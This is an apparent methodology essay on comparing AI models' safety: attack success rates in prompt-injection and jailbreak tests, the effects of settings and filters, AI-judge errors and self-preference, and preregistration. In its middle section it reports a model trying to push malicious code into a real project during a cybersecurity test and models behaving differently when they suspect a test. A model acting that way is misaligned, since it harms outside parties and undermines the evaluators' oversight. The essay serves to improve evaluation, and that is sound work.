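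There is no such comparison for the other two exceptions, so nobody can tell whether thinking helped or hurt Gemini, which came last. The rule also limits what customers who leave thinking on can learn from the contest. The most successful kind of attack imitated a model's reasoning, and Dziemian and colleagues do not know how well it would work on a model that was actually reasoning.

### Filters, system prompts and hosting

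Anthropic's browser figures need some unpacking. Professional testers developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic ran them on four models in 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each. The company had kept these environments out of the models' training. It counted only the injections that a model actually viewed, and a program checked whether each one had worked. These are the results with thinking on:

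| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards on | Environments broken at least once, no safeguards | Environments broken at least once, safeguards on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 62.8% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% | 76.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.4% | 14.0% | 6.2% |

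The safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 60 but only roughly halved it for Sonnet 4.6. Without safeguards, attackers broke Opus 4.8 in 81 environments and Mythos Preview in 18. With safeguards, the counts were five and eight, which reverses the order of the two models, but a difference that small could easily be luck. The data show that the safeguards removed Mythos Preview's large lead, but not that Opus 4.8 became the safer of the two.

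Nor did the safeguards work equally well everywhere. When the models controlled a computer's desktop and the attacker had 200 attempts, the attacker broke Opus 4.8 in seven of 14 test cases without safeguards and eight with them. (In the extra case, one attempt in 200 succeeded.)

A developer with strong filters benefits when an evaluator tests finished products. VentureBeat points out that the 0.5% figure applies to Anthropic's own browser products and the API comes without those safeguards. A company that builds its own browser agent on the API should therefore not expect that figure.

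A firm that sells protection gains when the evaluator tests models without filters. Cisco tested base models, and SiliconANGLE reports that the findings are meant to inform its own security product, Cisco's AI Defense. Testing base models is reasonable, since many businesses build on them, but the results are a poor measure of how much protection a customer already has.

System prompts can also affect safety results. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt. Testing Claude through the API with no system prompt and a competitor through its chat app would put Claude at a disadvantage.

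Even a model's name and access route may not identify what the evaluator tested. Microsoft offers two versions of Claude Opus 4.8, one hosted on Anthropic's infrastructure and one on Microsoft's. The Microsoft-hosted version initially lacked some features, including code execution, so tests that needed those features could run only on the Anthropic-hosted version. This is not evidence that the versions differ in safety, but readers cannot use the results to check whether they do if the evaluator records only "Opus 4.8".

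These differences make it risky to compare figures from developers' own system cards. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. That is a failure rate of about 3.7%, which looks far better than Anthropic's 31.5% and far worse than the 0.5%. Neither comparison is valid, because Anthropic used newly developed attacks against a browser.

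### Which competing models to include

A developer can look better by comparing its newest model with a competitor's older one. On the Arena benchmark, attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that gap arises because the benchmark included 344 attacks chosen because they had succeeded against the older model. But even if all 344 succeeded again on the older model and none worked on the newer one, the remaining attacks would succeed about 37% of the time on the older model and 18% on the newer. A developer whose model had a 30% attack success rate could therefore rank above or below Google, depending on which Gemini model it included.

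Choosing a competitor's cheaper model can make the competitor look safer. In Cisco's longer conversations, attacks succeeded 24.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 but only 12.2% against the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Claude Opus 4.6, at 16.2%, did clearly better than GPT-5.4 and worse than GPT-5.4 Mini, though the gap with Mini could be chance. In the Arena, by contrast, Anthropic's smallest model was the easiest of its three to break. An evaluator cannot assume that a developer's flagship is its safest model, and has to explain why a particular model represents the company.

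Omitting a model can also change who appears to win. Cisco's comparison of 27 May 2026 did not include GPT-5.5, although OpenAI had published its system card on 23 April, probably because testing and writing take time. It is unclear whether the omission hurt OpenAI, because GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 with thinking on OpenAI's own connector test. If evaluators published a cut-off date, readers could tell whether a model arrived too late or was left out by choice.

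Adding a model after testing starts makes its score harder to compare with the others. GPT-5.1 joined the Arena at the start of the second of two main waves, so its score comes only from that wave. By then contestants had practised and could reuse methods that had worked on other models, which would put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The second wave's scenarios may also have been easier or harder than the first's. Dziemian and colleagues disclose the late entry. They could remove most of the mismatch by scoring every model on the second wave alone, but this would discard many results for the other 12 models.

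### Updates and early access

A developer can change a system after a test without changing its name. In a post on its browser defences, Anthropic reported results for an automated attacker given 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. An evaluator who tested Opus before the improvement and Sonnet after it would rank Sonnet well ahead, at 1.9% against 7.6%, although Opus had the lower rate under all three conditions.

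Anthropic announced this change. A silent update is harder to spot, and one failed attack is poor evidence of it, because models do not respond the same way every time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many of the attacks failed. An evaluator who suspects an update needs to rerun a large set of attacks and compare the success rates.

Open-weight models are easier to keep fixed, since anyone can save a copy of the files. For proprietary models, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends stable access, which means evaluators can keep using the same model after the developer has replaced it. Without such access, other researchers may be unable to repeat a test, and a developer can answer an unfavourable result by pointing out that the tested version is gone.

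Evaluators sometimes receive a model before its release. For instance, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, which it labels "Preview". That label is useful because a developer may continue training after handing over a snapshot, in which case the results describe a model that customers never used.

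Early access can also give one developer a head start on repairs. If an evaluator reports 20 faults to developer A before release, A can fix them before the ranking appears, while a competitor whose model is already on sale learns of its faults from the published table. To reduce this advantage, the evaluator can publish the score of the version it first tested, give every developer the same number of days to make repairs, and report the repaired models' scores in a separate column. Pre-release tests may also be rushed. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rushed test may find fewer faults, which could again favour the developer that granted early access.

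### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it, even if the evaluator has fixed every setting. The best evidence is from July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out whether other models would do the same. Each challenge had a permitted target, and the team measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead. Nobody was trying to trick the models, so this tested whether they would misbehave on their own initiative, not whether they could resist an attack.

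Mythos 5 attempted delivery in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates were 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never attempted it.

Järviniemi and colleagues looked for two kinds of recognition in the models' written reasoning. A model may notice that its surroundings are fake and behave worse than it would in reality because it expects no harm to follow, which would make it look less safe than it is. Or it may suspect that the test is about its conduct and behave better, which would make it look safer than it is. A ranking can therefore underrate the safety of some models and overrate that of others.

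Both kinds of recognition varied greatly between models. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the others. Mythos 5 said in only 2% of runs that its conduct might be under test. Newer Anthropic models said this far more often and misbehaved much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether they were better behaved or better at spotting the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about how to explain the improvement.

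A rough upper limit on a model's rate of misbehavior without suspicion is a + s, where a is the share of runs in which it misbehaved and s is the share in which it voiced suspicion. The rate would be that high if the model behaved well in every suspicious run but would have misbehaved in all of them without the suspicion. For Mythos 5 the limit is 62%, just above its measured 60%. But a model that misbehaved in 1% of runs and voiced suspicion in half of them could have a rate anywhere from 1% to 51%. The limit accounts only for suspicion that a model writes down. When the team asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the test was for, it identified a test of conduct 45% of the time, though the question may have prompted the thought.

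Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even in runs where the model calls its surroundings fake. In reconstructions of the July incident, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that its target was simulated, and it kept attacking in situations where, when asked directly, it said that a real person would be harmed. Discarding these runs would favour models that make such excuses. The team did leave GPT-6 Astra out of the reconstructions because it recognised the simulation so often, but they explained why and included it in the main test with a warning, so readers can still see its 32% result.

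Ordinary limits on the test also affected the ranking. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its working text, and might have misbehaved more in longer runs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, so it might have scored above zero if misbehaving had been easier.

The same problem could arise in a jailbreak ranking if some models refuse more firmly when a request looks like a test. An evaluator can make its tests more realistic and publish, beside each model's score, how often the model's output mentioned a possible test. Neither step shows how the model would have responded if it had not treated the request as a test.

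### As customers get it, or the same settings for all

Two rules for choosing settings are defensible. Under the first, "as customers get it", the evaluator tests every system as the developer sells it, with its default reasoning mode, system prompt and filters. This shows which product is hardest to break today. It suits a school or company that will use the product unchanged, and it credits developers for filters that protect people.

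Customers do not all get the same system, so the evaluator has to choose between the chat app, the API and sometimes several hosts, and a developer can change its default the next day. A product may also rank well on safety because its filters block harmless work. Anthropic accepted slightly weaker protection in coding for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.7 in exchange for fewer false alarms, and a ranking based only on successful attacks would penalise that decision.

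Under the "same settings for all" rule, the evaluator switches off filters where possible and gives every model the same reasoning mode and system prompt. This measures how well the models resist attack on their own, which matters to a business that will add its own protections and to anyone worried about attackers who get around filters. The institute's tests were closer to this rule. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) points out that the original test ran without the cyber safeguards the company applies to its general-release models.

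Testing models with identical settings does not always treat them equally. Switching reasoning off changes nothing for a model that never had it, but puts another model into a mode that its customers may rarely use. Some safeguards cannot be made the same across models. For example, Anthropic's safeguards include detectors trained on a model's internal workings, which an outside evaluator could not simply attach to a competitor's proprietary model.

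A comparison is harder to interpret when some models run with settings chosen for the test and others run in their production configuration. For the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a week-long contest in which testers attacked Claude models with thinking set high and the usual product protections off. Competing models ran in their production configuration, including any safeguards. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 did better than all comparable frontier models. Turning off Claude's protections cannot explain that lead, because it could only have put Claude at a disadvantage. The thinking setting might explain some of it, since competitors' defaults may have involved less reasoning. Rerunning the successful attacks on every model in both configurations would help separate the effects of the thinking setting and the protections.

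An evaluator should publish both rankings if it has the resources. If it can produce only one, it should state the rule in the title, for example "Resistance of chat products at default settings".

### A version record and when to retest

Each model in a ranking needs a record detailed enough for someone else to set up the same test. The entries below describe an invented model:

| Item | Sample entry |
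|---|---|
| Model | Example 4, identifier example-4-2026-10-02 (for open weights, a digital fingerprint of the files) |
| Why this model | Developer's most capable model on general sale at the cut-off date, 15 October 2026 |
| Models left out | Example 4 Mini, for cost; Example 5, released 20 October |
| Rule | As customers get it |
| Access | Developer's API, ordinary paid account, European servers |
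| Reasoning | Off, which is the default; also tested with it on |
| System prompt | None; the API adds none that the developer discloses |
| Filters | Developer's defaults on; no exemption for the evaluator |
| Other settings | Default randomness; limit of 8,000 words per answer; agent software version 2.3 |
| Test dates | 19 to 30 October 2026; service unavailable for six hours on 24 October |
| Developer's early access | Saw no attacks or results before 30 October |
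| Signs of test recognition | Voiced suspicion in 4% of runs |
| Check set | 1,000 attacks: 5.0% succeeded on the first day and 5.4% on the last |

The check set is a fixed group of attacks that the evaluator reruns to detect unannounced changes to a model. With 1,000 attacks and a success rate near 5%, chance alone would rarely move the result by more than two percentage points. But an evaluator who checked 24 models every week against a two-point threshold could get about one false alarm a week. A three-point threshold would reduce that to about one every 20 weeks but would miss smaller changes. The developer can see every attack that the evaluator sends to its service, so the check set should not include any attacks that the ranking depends on.

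A workable rule is to retest a model when its identifier, default reasoning mode, system prompt or filters change, when its check-set rate moves by more than three points, or when 90 days pass. The 90-day limit is a judgement call, but scores go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against the successor to Opus 4.8 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software.

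When a model changes, the evaluator should run the same attacks on the new version and on the models ranked next to it, all within the same two weeks. Until then, the old score should stay in the table with its test date and a note that the model has changed.

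## Judging whether an attack succeeded

Claude 3.5 Sonnet can look less safe than Claude Haiku or much safer under the same attack, depending on how the answers are judged. Chouldechova and colleagues take this example from a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and others, who scored their attack with two judges. The attack success rate was 40% for Sonnet and 24% for Haiku when a program applied fixed rules, and 36% for Sonnet and 64% for Haiku when ChatGPT was the judge.

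### People, programs and AI models as judges

A program can judge an attack well when success leaves a trace. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a program checked whether the agent had taken the specified harmful action. An AI judge then scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack from the user, and the attack counted only if every score was above 7. Dziemian and colleagues used both judges in 32 of the 41 scenarios, only the program in seven and only the AI judge in two.

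Programs and AI judges tend to make different mistakes. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that typed commands into a computer and encountered hidden instructions meant to divert them. The program and the AI judge disagreed on 10.8% of runs, and in about three-quarters of those only the AI judge recorded a success. The team read 50 of the disputed runs. In the runs that only the AI judge marked as successes, the agent had typically started to follow the hidden instruction without finishing, so the program found no evidence. When only the program recorded a success, it had usually counted an ordinary step, such as writing a file, as part of the attack.

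Some evaluators have a program search chat answers for phrases of refusal and count any answer without one as a successful attack. *PandaGuard* (2025) found that this rule gave much higher attack success rates than AI judges did, for every kind of harm, attack and defence in its tests. Phrase matching can also miss successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that one phrase-matching program scored at 0% on every model, while a newer judge gave it success rates of up to 43% on GPT models.

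Evaluators usually check programs and AI judges against people, but people disagree too. Nguyen and colleagues gave three annotators a written rule that an agent has complied if it acts on a hidden instruction, but not if it merely notices or discusses it. Their agreement was 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a child-safety ranking of seven models, asked parents whether answers were acceptable without giving them formal criteria. A second parent agreed with the first 78% of the time, a kappa of 0.53. The written rule may explain part of the difference, though child safety is probably also harder to judge.

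AI judges mark most large tests because people are slow and expensive. An AI judge's verdicts are not perfectly repeatable. When Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the same 388 runs twice, it gave the same verdict both times on 90.2% of them.

### How judge errors create a gap between models

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Let a be the true success rate under the written criterion. A share a of attacks succeed, and the judge catches a fraction TPR of them. The remaining 1 − a fail, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction FPR of them. Together these give:

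expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The figures in the earlier example from Chouldechova and colleagues (two models that each fail half the time, a judge that is 80% accurate on both, and scores of 46% and 60%) are enough to work out the error rates. When a is 0.5, TPR + FPR equals twice the score, and an accuracy of 80% means that TPR − FPR is 0.6. The judge therefore has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on model A, and 0.90 and 0.30 on model B:

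A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

This is differential judge error, a judge's tendency to make mistakes at different rates on different models' answers. Reporting only that the judge was 80% accurate on both models would not reveal it.

False positives matter most when the models are robust. If A and B each really failed 1% of the time, the same error rates would produce scores of 16.6% and 30.6%, and almost all of the recorded failures would be false positives.

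A judge's false positives inflate attack success rates more when each goal gets many attempts. Suppose two models never give a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of the first model's answers and 0.1% of the second's. If a goal counts as broken when at least one of 100 independent attempts is flagged, the first model's expected attack success rate is 63% and the second's is 10%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar problem when comparing attacks. In one test, the attack with the highest reported success rate generated many answers and picked the most harmful-looking. After a correction for false positives, it had the lowest rate. The paper suggests collecting several flagged answers per goal instead of stopping at the first.

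### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows the error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For model A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 50%, and for model B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, also 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this kind of correction, in which the evaluator estimates the error rates from answers that both people and the judge have labelled.

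Those estimates are uncertain, and the uncertainty carries over into the corrected score. Suppose people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers from each model, and the estimated error rates happen to be exactly right. Even if the evaluator has enough test results to make the raw scores precise, the 95% margin of error on each corrected score is about 9 percentage points. The margin on the gap between the models is about 13 points, almost as large as the false gap of 14 points that the correction removed. To reduce the margin on the gap to 3 points, people would have to label about 1,800 answers of each kind from each model.

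It is tempting to save work by estimating one pair of error rates from all the models together. In this example, that makes the ranking worse than no correction at all:

| Method | Model A | Model B | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw score | 46% | 60% | 14 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Corrected with average error rates (TPR 0.83, FPR 0.23) | 38% | 62% | 23 |

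*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to justify any shared correction. It treats a large difference between models in J, conventionally TPR minus FPR, as a strong warning sign. But a small difference doesn't show that a shared correction is justified. J is 0.6 for both models here, so the evaluator has to compare their TPRs and FPRs separately.

For very robust models, the correction may be of little use. The three Claude models in the Arena all scored 1.3% or less. If people found no false alarms among 100 harmless answers, the false positive rate could still be as high as 3%, well above all three scores. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless answers without a false alarm. When successes are this rare, it takes less work for people to check every one, and Claude Opus 4.5 had only about 60. This removes the false positives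 but doesn't find the attacks that the judge missed.

### Errors that differ from model to model

A judge can make more errors on one model's answers than on another's. In an early example, Andriushchenko and others noticed that Claude 2.1, which Anthropic replaced long ago, had a distinctive way of answering safely that both their rule-based program and their GPT-4 judge often misclassified as harmful. Other models' answers rarely caused this mistake. A ranking based on either judge would have made Claude 2.1 look less safe than it was.

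Answer length may also mislead judges. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that measured attack success rates fall as models write longer answers. Adding text to the end of a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless, so they suspect that judges make different errors on long answers. But length can also indicate that an answer really is unacceptable. In *CAREBench*, unacceptable answers were generally longer than acceptable ones according to both the AI judges and the human labels, perhaps because a model that complies with a bad request has more to write.

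Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changes such as a different output style could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. If half of each model's answers were harmful, a model that wrote in a style the judge handled badly could gain a false lead of 12 points over one that did not.

*MultiBreak* (2026) compared the verdicts of two AI judges with those of people on answers from five models. The GPT judge agreed with people especially poorly on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3. Two newer judges produced attack success rates that differed by about 30% when they scored DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

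*A Coin Flip for Safety* used 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models. On a sample split equally between harmful and harmless answers, four judges did little better than a coin toss on average. One judge was right as little as 45% of the time about Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests, but up to 58% of the time about Gemma-27B's.

The coin-toss comparison uses only answers that another AI judge had already flagged as harmful, so it leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of an ordinary test. By the paper's count, the people who labelled these answers agreed that just 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful. The sample is good evidence that judges struggle with doubtful answers and that their accuracy varies by model, but it does not measure their accuracy on a whole test or show how many harmful answers the first judge missed.

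### AI judges and models from the same developer

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of related models, more than their content justifies. Much of the research concerns judging which answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But judges also favoured some of their own wrong answers, particularly on tasks they performed poorly on.

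The same may not happen in safety judging. A model trained to avoid a certain kind of harm might be especially quick to notice it, even in its own answers. *ADVERSA* (March 2026) called the question open because its 15 conversations were too few to settle it. Several larger studies have since tested it.

*INFUSE* comes closest to a ranking based on attacks. It used judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to score the same 2,996 runs. Compared with the average of the other two judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave an attack success rate 1.0 percentage point lower for OpenAI's models and 1.5 points higher for everyone else's. This made it about 2.4 points more lenient towards OpenAI's models (calculated before rounding). The gap is small compared with the benchmark's range of scores, 3.2% to 41.9%, and the three judges ranked the models similarly, but it could still change the order of two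 models with close scores.

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues also found that AI judges in the child-safety ranking were lenient towards models from their own family. Across 7,489 verdicts from three judges, the odds that a judge would call an answer unacceptable were about 30% lower if the answer came from its own family, after allowing for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed. A judge that would otherwise reject 30% of a model's answers would then reject 23%. The analysis treats verdicts on the same answer as independent, so the result is probably less certain than its tiny p-value suggests. The leniency had little effect on the order of the models, because most of the differences between them were larger than the effect.

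Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, studied a different kind of safety. Afrasyab deleted half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations and asked whether four models noticed the gap or gave a confident answer anyway. The choice of judge changed which models looked safest:

| Model | Over-confident answers, GPT-5.5 as only judge | Over-confident answers, three judges from other developers |
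|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 came second when it scored its own answers, but third and close to last when the other judges scored them. Part of this 16-point difference arose because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall. Adjusting for that leaves about 11 points, which could still be due to chance with only 50 conversations. The evidence of self-preference is stronger across the four developers together (p = 0.04, the lowest value this test could produce). GPT-5.5 came third when all four judges scored every model, and stayed third when Afrasyab removed any one judge.

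Studies can greatly overstate a judge model's self-preference if they do not account for how leniently it scores all answers. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which concerns psychological safety, reports that a Gemini judge gave its own family's answers an average score of 4.14, while judges from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the same answers an average of 3.16. But across all answers, the Gemini judge averaged 4.56 and the other two about 3.86. The Gemini judge's general leniency therefore accounts for about 0.7 points of the 0.98-point gap.

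Two studies found no self-preference. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), which examined how AI systems describe their creators' controversies, tested judges from seven companies and found no significant partiality in any. *VirtualCrime* (2026) found none in five pairings of a judge with a model from the same provider, but a small effect could easily go undetected in so few pairings.

These studies show self-preference in some safety judging as well as in quality judging. It can change the order of closely ranked models but could not by itself produce a tenfold difference between them. Its cause is less clear. A judge may favour a familiar writing style, or it may have learned the same standard of acceptable behaviour as the model it is judging. If the cause is a shared standard, hiding the model's name would not help.

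### What counts as harm

Giving the judge a neutral definition of harm may not stop it from applying its developer's view of safety. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI judges and found that they were unlikely to change their verdicts when given a definition that differed from the one they already had.

Some scoring instructions explicitly adopt one developer's rules. The judge's instructions in *Paper Summary Attack* (2025), for example, refer to OpenAI's usage policy. A ranking that used such a rubric would test every model on OpenAI's rules, including models whose developers may never have adopted them. The rules also change. OpenAI had revised its policy several times, so Chouldechova and colleagues had to look up an old version to check the 160 "harmful" requests in the jailbreak study they reread.

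Few of the political requests clearly broke the policy. Most asked whether a model *could* help with a task such as writing campaign emails, without naming a campaign. Meta's Llama 3 sometimes replied by asking for details, which harms nobody. The study still reported success rates above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to follow OpenAI's rules. The mistake was in the requests, so a more accurate judge would not have fixed it. Before testing, an evaluator should have people check that a helpful answer to each request would break the written criterion, and remove any request that fails.

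Even with valid requests, the evaluator has to decide how bad an answer must be to count. *CAREBench* combines its judges' scores on a scale from 1 to 5 and counts anything from 1.7 upwards as a failure. Its instructions describe a 2 as benign content that might be borderline in a strict setting. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues say openly that they measure how often models fail and not how badly. They also report how many answers scored 4 or more, the level for advice or tools that directly help someone exploit a child. Dividing those counts by the 500 prompts gives a different order:

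| Model | Score of 1.7 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 10% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 34% | 14% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 33% | 25% |

GPT-5.4 is the worst of the three by the first measure and the best by the second. Its most common failure was to refuse a request and then suggest an alternative that the judges thought could still help the offender. A parent choosing a chatbot may care about every such failure, while a police force may care mainly about the most dangerous answers.

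Papers also disagree about how to score instructions that would not work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts an answer as harmful if the model tries to comply, even if its instructions are wrong. *BioDisclose* (2026) instead grades biomedical answers by how much critical technical detail they disclose. A weak model that complies but produces nonsense would look unsafe on the first definition and might look fairly safe on the second. Counting attempts to comply is better for measuring how reliably a model refuses, while grading technical detail is better for measuring how much it helps a real attacker.

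Experts can also disagree about the same answers. Two independent clinicians in Afrasyab's study accepted 52% and 70% of 50 answers, while the four AI judges accepted between 66% and 84%. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. A judge's TPR and FPR therefore depend on whose rulings the evaluator treats as correct, so the evaluator should publish results for each expert as well as for the majority.

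### Safeguards

The evaluator should write the rubric before seeing any answers, ideally as part of a public plan. It should specify how to score difficult cases, such as partial compliance, a refusal followed by risky advice, and instructions that would not work. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) also gives the judges a description of the specific risk in each scenario, hidden from the tested model, so that they have less room to apply their own idea of harm.

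Evaluators should also set the threshold for a successful attack before they see the results. Dziemian and colleagues took the Arena's threshold of 7 from earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose their threshold and the weight of each judge to match human labels as closely as possible, and the best match gave 70% of the weight to Claude Opus 4.6, one of the ranked models. They checked that the ranking held up without Opus as a judge. Evaluators could avoid the problem by tuning the judges on answers from models outside the ranking.

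Judges, whether people or AI models, should not know which model wrote an answer. Deleting the name from the file is not enough, because models sometimes name themselves in their answers, as in one *CAREBench* answer that contains "I'm Gemini". Style can also identify a model, and it is harder to hide. In *K-Bench* (2026), which judges the quality of work on scientific requests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge but was markedly less strict on its own answers. It also ranked another OpenAI model second of nine, while both other judges ranked that model fourth. The judges had not seen any names, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognized the style, or it may have applied a different standard of quality. Rewriting every answer in a neutral style could remove the clues, but it might also remove the detail that made an answer harmful. The evaluator can at least test the blinding by asking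 each judge to guess which model wrote each answer in a sample.

People should check answers from every ranked model, including those the judge passed as safe, because checking only flagged answers would not show what the judge missed. They should decide whether each attack succeeded before seeing the judge's verdict. Nguyen and colleagues checked 219 runs this way and found that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had missed 24 of the 60 successful attacks. They had deliberately included many disputed runs, so its usual miss rate is probably lower. The sample was large enough to assess the judge overall, but with only about 11 runs for each of the 19 models, it was far too small to correct each model's score.

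Using several judges from different developers can help. In the same sample, a majority vote of three AI judges caught 95% of the successful attacks, compared with 60% for GPT-4o-mini alone. But judges can make the same mistakes. The stricter clinician in Afrasyab's study rejected about a quarter of the answers that all four AI judges had accepted, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which judges almost all agreed and were consistently wrong.

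The simplest protection against self-preference is a judge whose developer has no model in the ranking. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude for this reason in a test that included no Anthropic models, then had a judge from another developer re-mark a sample of 250 answers. A ranking that covers all the leading developers may leave no suitable outside judge. It is safer to score every model with the same panel of judges and to publish, as a check, the scores with each developer's judge excluded from scoring its own models. If the main ranking used that exclusion, models from different developers would face different panels, some stricter than others.

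Some AI judges refuse to assess harmful material. For this reason, *BioDisclose* did not base its main results on a safety-trained judge. In one part of Afrasyab's study, OpenAI's filters blocked every request. The evaluator should report how many verdicts are missing for each model and should not count them as safe. Counting them as safe could make a model look safer because its answers were alarming enough to trigger the judge's filters.

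The evaluator should publish the judge's true positive rate and false positive rate separately for each model, along with the number of human labels used to estimate them. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend this and note that jailbreak studies rarely do it. The evaluator should also report the corrected score and its margin of error beside each raw score. If the difference between two models' scores is within its margin of error, the table should list them as tied.

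## Registering the comparison before testing

Even when an evaluator's attacks, settings and judges are sensible, readers of the finished table cannot tell whether the evaluator picked them before or after seeing which model they favour. Preregistration means depositing a dated study plan in a public record before collecting the data, so that anyone can later check the report against it. Medical researchers have the most experience with preregistration.

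Clinical trial teams enter their trials in a public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov, run by the US National Library of Medicine. Each entry lists the condition, the treatments, the funders and the outcomes the team will measure, including a primary outcome that is meant to determine the trial's conclusion. The register dates and keeps every version of an entry, so readers can see any changes the team makes to its plan.

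As Oostrom reports, the journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors would publish a trial that began on or after 1 July 2005 only if the team had registered it before enrolling patients. Teams with trials already under way had to register them by 13 September 2005, before submitting a report. A company that hoped to publish a win therefore had to register the trial before it knew the result, so its losing trials were on record too.

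US law is looser and allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols. That does little harm in a trial that lasts for months. But an AI evaluator could run a whole comparison, discard it and run another within 21 days, so registration has to come before the first attack.

### Evidence that registration helps

Oostrom found that drugs performed better in trials funded by their makers, and that this sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after 2005 than before. The effect was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though only at the 10% significance level. That difference fell just short of significance at the 10% level (p = 0.112) when Oostrom also separated published from unpublished trials.

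Registered and unregistered trials of the same pair of drugs had similar patient numbers, doses and lengths, but the registered ones took place about ten years later. In those years Congress passed a law on reporting results, and companies published a growing share of their registered trials. Oostrom could not separate the effect of registration from these other changes.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found a larger change across 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later. The later teams had all registered their trials before publication, which none of the earlier teams had done.

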